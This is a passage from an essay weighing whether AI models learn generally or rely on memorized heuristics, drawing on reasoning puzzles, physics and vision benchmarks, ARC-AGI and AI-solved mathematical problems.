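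The heuristics account predicts this result, because a rule such as "subtract a number that comes with a word like 'small'" fits many ordinary school problems. But people make the same kind of mistake. When asked the age of a captain whose ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, many schoolchildren add the numbers and answer 36. People can still learn new subjects, so this kind of mistake doesn't show that a model lacks a general learning ability.

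A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), used puzzles that researchers can make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Reasoning models solved small puzzles but began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. With eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came after about 40 moves.

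The paper interprets this as a collapse in reasoning. Critics pointed out that a puzzle can take many moves without being hard. Solving the Tower of Hanoi for N disks means moving the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the N − 1 disks on top of it. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several of the same models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they were very accurate, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take more than 160,000 tokens even at five tokens a move, which is more than many models could then produce in one answer.

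Output limits cannot explain the failures at eight disks, since 255 moves fit easily, but occasional mistakes can. A model that gets each move wrong 2.5% of the time makes its first mistake after about 40 moves on average, and it completes 255 moves without a mistake about 0.2% of the time. To finish half its attempts, it would need an error rate below 0.3% a move. A model could therefore follow the correct procedure and still seem to collapse, much as models adding long numbers make occasional carrying errors. Many people who know the procedure would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. However, the program is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because it appears in many textbooks and a model may remember it.

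Another of the paper's puzzles, about ferrying people across a river, included starting positions with no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. Every solver fails on those, so failing on them is not evidence for either account.

### Research calculations with something changed

School problems and textbook puzzles are now too easy to measure the strongest models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer. To make a problem, physicists commonly took a calculation they had recently published and changed part of it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The test resembles *GSM-Symbolic* but is much harder.

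Each agent worked through the problems once with web search and once without. The table gives the number of problems it solved.

| Agent | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The weaker agents' errors often resemble those on the school tests. One problem takes a published calculation about a black string, a relative of a black hole, in five dimensions and asks for the result in four. Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. GLM also wrongly treated another problem as equivalent to a different one. Even Claude Opus 5.5 once used the starting values from a published paper although the question gave different ones, but only when it could look the paper up. In each case the agent stuck to the familiar version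 of a problem that had been changed, as the heuristics account predicts.

Failures of this kind became rarer as the agents became more capable. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the agent's answers matched the corrected solutions. The only problem that no agent solved was to find an equation whose solution is a given curve. This problem is a weak test of generality because finding the intended answer also depends on reading the question's terms loosely.

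The small difference between the two columns is surprising because many of the problems need formulas from the research literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of that literature. This could support the heuristics account, since a system with so many stored techniques needs only to pick one and adapt it. But adapting it correctly 46 times out of 50, across more fields than any one physicist could cover, also requires a reliable way to tell which parts of a technique still apply, which the weaker agents lacked.

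Checking only the final answer may also miss some failures. *PHYRD* (2026) requires derivations as well as results, and 43 of its 106 problems change the theoretical conditions of a published paper. The remaining failures include missing arguments and misunderstood theoretical structure as well as algebra errors.

### Easy questions, more than once

Kelly and colleagues at Google took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people, but the researchers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. They tested 18 models, and the five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers.

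If a model's score drops when it must answer each question correctly several times in a row, that is a sign that its errors come and go, from one try to the next or from one wording to another. A model that has a 97% chance of being right on each try, with independent errors, would be right five times in a row about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). A model that always fails the same 3% of questions and never errs on the others would still score 97%. The heuristics account predicts errors that depend on wording, but random slips fit either account. A person with a 99% chance of being right on each try would also score lower under repetition, at about 95% for five tries.

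Other vision tests do find lasting blind spots. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks of intuitive visual judgement. Perception errors, such as misjudging which way something faces, caused 53% of them, and abstract reasoning errors only 5%. When at least five models failed a task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 16% of 2,876 items in all three runs, including 62% of the counting items. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first on 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model on some of the others.

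This unevenness resembles the results in Go, since a system can be excellent on average and still fail consistently on a type of case that seems simple to people. But systems may also share failures because several companies train similar networks on similar data. Those networks may all lack the same information about a picture, and general learning ability cannot recover details that a network never received. The finding that abstract reasoning causes so few errors gives some support to this explanation.

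People make consistent errors of their own on such tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) asks questions about a scene after something in it has moved. People got 84% right when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer. On questions about which object is nearer, they got 54% of the changed cases right, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. The leading models were better than people at judging distances. This comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but the results do show that people sometimes keep an old answer after conditions change.

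### Tasks without a precedent

A better test of learning uses tasks that no one could have practised. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules change from puzzle to puzzle, so stored answers don't help. But the puzzles share a format and ideas such as symmetry and counting, so a developer can train a system on thousands of similar ones. Success may then show that the system recombines familiar operations well. More recent versions of the test use small games without instructions to make that harder.

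*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews many such benchmarks and concludes that people still have an advantage on genuinely new tasks and on learning from few examples, though the advantage is shrinking from one benchmark to the next. One example is GAIA, whose questions are simple for people but take several steps and tools to answer. When it came out in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. Agents have improved a great deal since.

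The review also compares how much data children and language models need. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. This difference is evidence against the idea that pretraining is an efficient way to learn, but it is weaker evidence about the trained network, which may learn new tasks quickly once pretraining is done.

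Models are also poor judges of their own limits. The review cites a 2024 study in which language models mostly stated a confidence of 80% to 100% whether or not they were right. Human experts usually know roughly where their competence ends, though they are far from perfectly calibrated. A general learner should become less certain when conditions change, so this overconfidence favours the heuristics account, as do KataGo's 99% estimates. However, the language models in the study are now old, and the finding may not apply to the newest ones.

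### Solving open problems

If a network only had rules that fitted its training data, it should do worst on problems that no one has solved. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of open mathematical problems.

In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of n points has n − 1 such pairs, a square grid has almost 2n, and cleverly scaled grids have slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

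Another result settles how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. In November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes 10¹² operations and the new one takes 10,000^(9/4), or 10⁹.

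Chandra and colleagues also list the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. OpenAI's proof shows that they can. Another solved problem concerns an infinite grid whose links are each open with the same probability. Above a critical probability, the open links form an infinite connected cluster. AI agents proved that no such cluster exists at exactly the critical probability in any dimension from two up. In some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training, so expert guidance cannot account for every success.

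The unit distance result disproved Erdős's conjecture, and the matrix multiplication result gave an exponent above the 2 that many researchers expected. A system that reproduced the opinions in its training data would have looked for proofs of the expected answers. This is evidence for a general ability, at least in mathematics, and against any version of the heuristics account in which networks only repeat familiar solutions.

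An agent could also solve an open problem by making many attempts and checking each one, even if its network merely recombines learned techniques and is usually wrong. Proofs are much easier to check than to find, and a program such as Lean can check them completely. Suppose that each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. After 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The checker discards the failures, so the public sees only the successful proof.

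The same arithmetic explains why Go programs lose to attackers. If a program blundered in one type of position in a thousand, an attacker who tried 3,000 types at random would also find a blunder 95% of the time. A system can therefore do very well at proof search, which needs only one success among many attempts, and still do badly on a worst-case test, which allows no large failure on any input.

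Blind search could not have found these proofs, however. Random guessing would produce a given 1,000-bit proof with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so even a success rate of one in a thousand requires a network that is very good at choosing promising steps in a problem it has never seen. This skill covers many branches of mathematics and might consist of a huge stock of techniques and good rules for combining them, which would fit Sodium's hypothesis. Human mathematicians also work largely by combining known techniques in new ways, so recombination does not show that an agent lacks a general ability.

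Mathematics is also unusually well suited to learning by trial and error. A wrong step wastes only time because the learner can discard a failed attempt, and the checker gives reliable feedback. In the terms of learning theory, there are no traps. Low regret over environments like these is much easier to achieve than low regret over a class that includes wars, chemistry experiments or opponents who study a system's weaknesses.

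Theoretical physics gives some idea of what happens when the checking is weaker. Agents now do its calculations almost perfectly, but Chandra and colleagues report that none had yet made a notable breakthrough on its own. They note that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, found a good question and turned it into something computable. They also find that agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. They base these remarks on experience and conversation, not measurement.

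The heuristics account predicts that systems will be better at calculating than at deciding which question to ask, because training supplies far more examples of finished calculations than of such decisions. A general learner might show the same gap. Feedback on a research direction can take years and is often ambiguous, so even an excellent learner would improve slowly.

Failures on school problems, physics calculations and open conjectures have all declined quickly, but that doesn't show that broader training caused the decline. Over the same few years, developers also made their models larger, trained them on problems with checkable answers, let them reason for longer and gave them tools. Testing whether breadth was responsible would require an experiment that varied only the range of training tasks, as researchers have done with small transformers.
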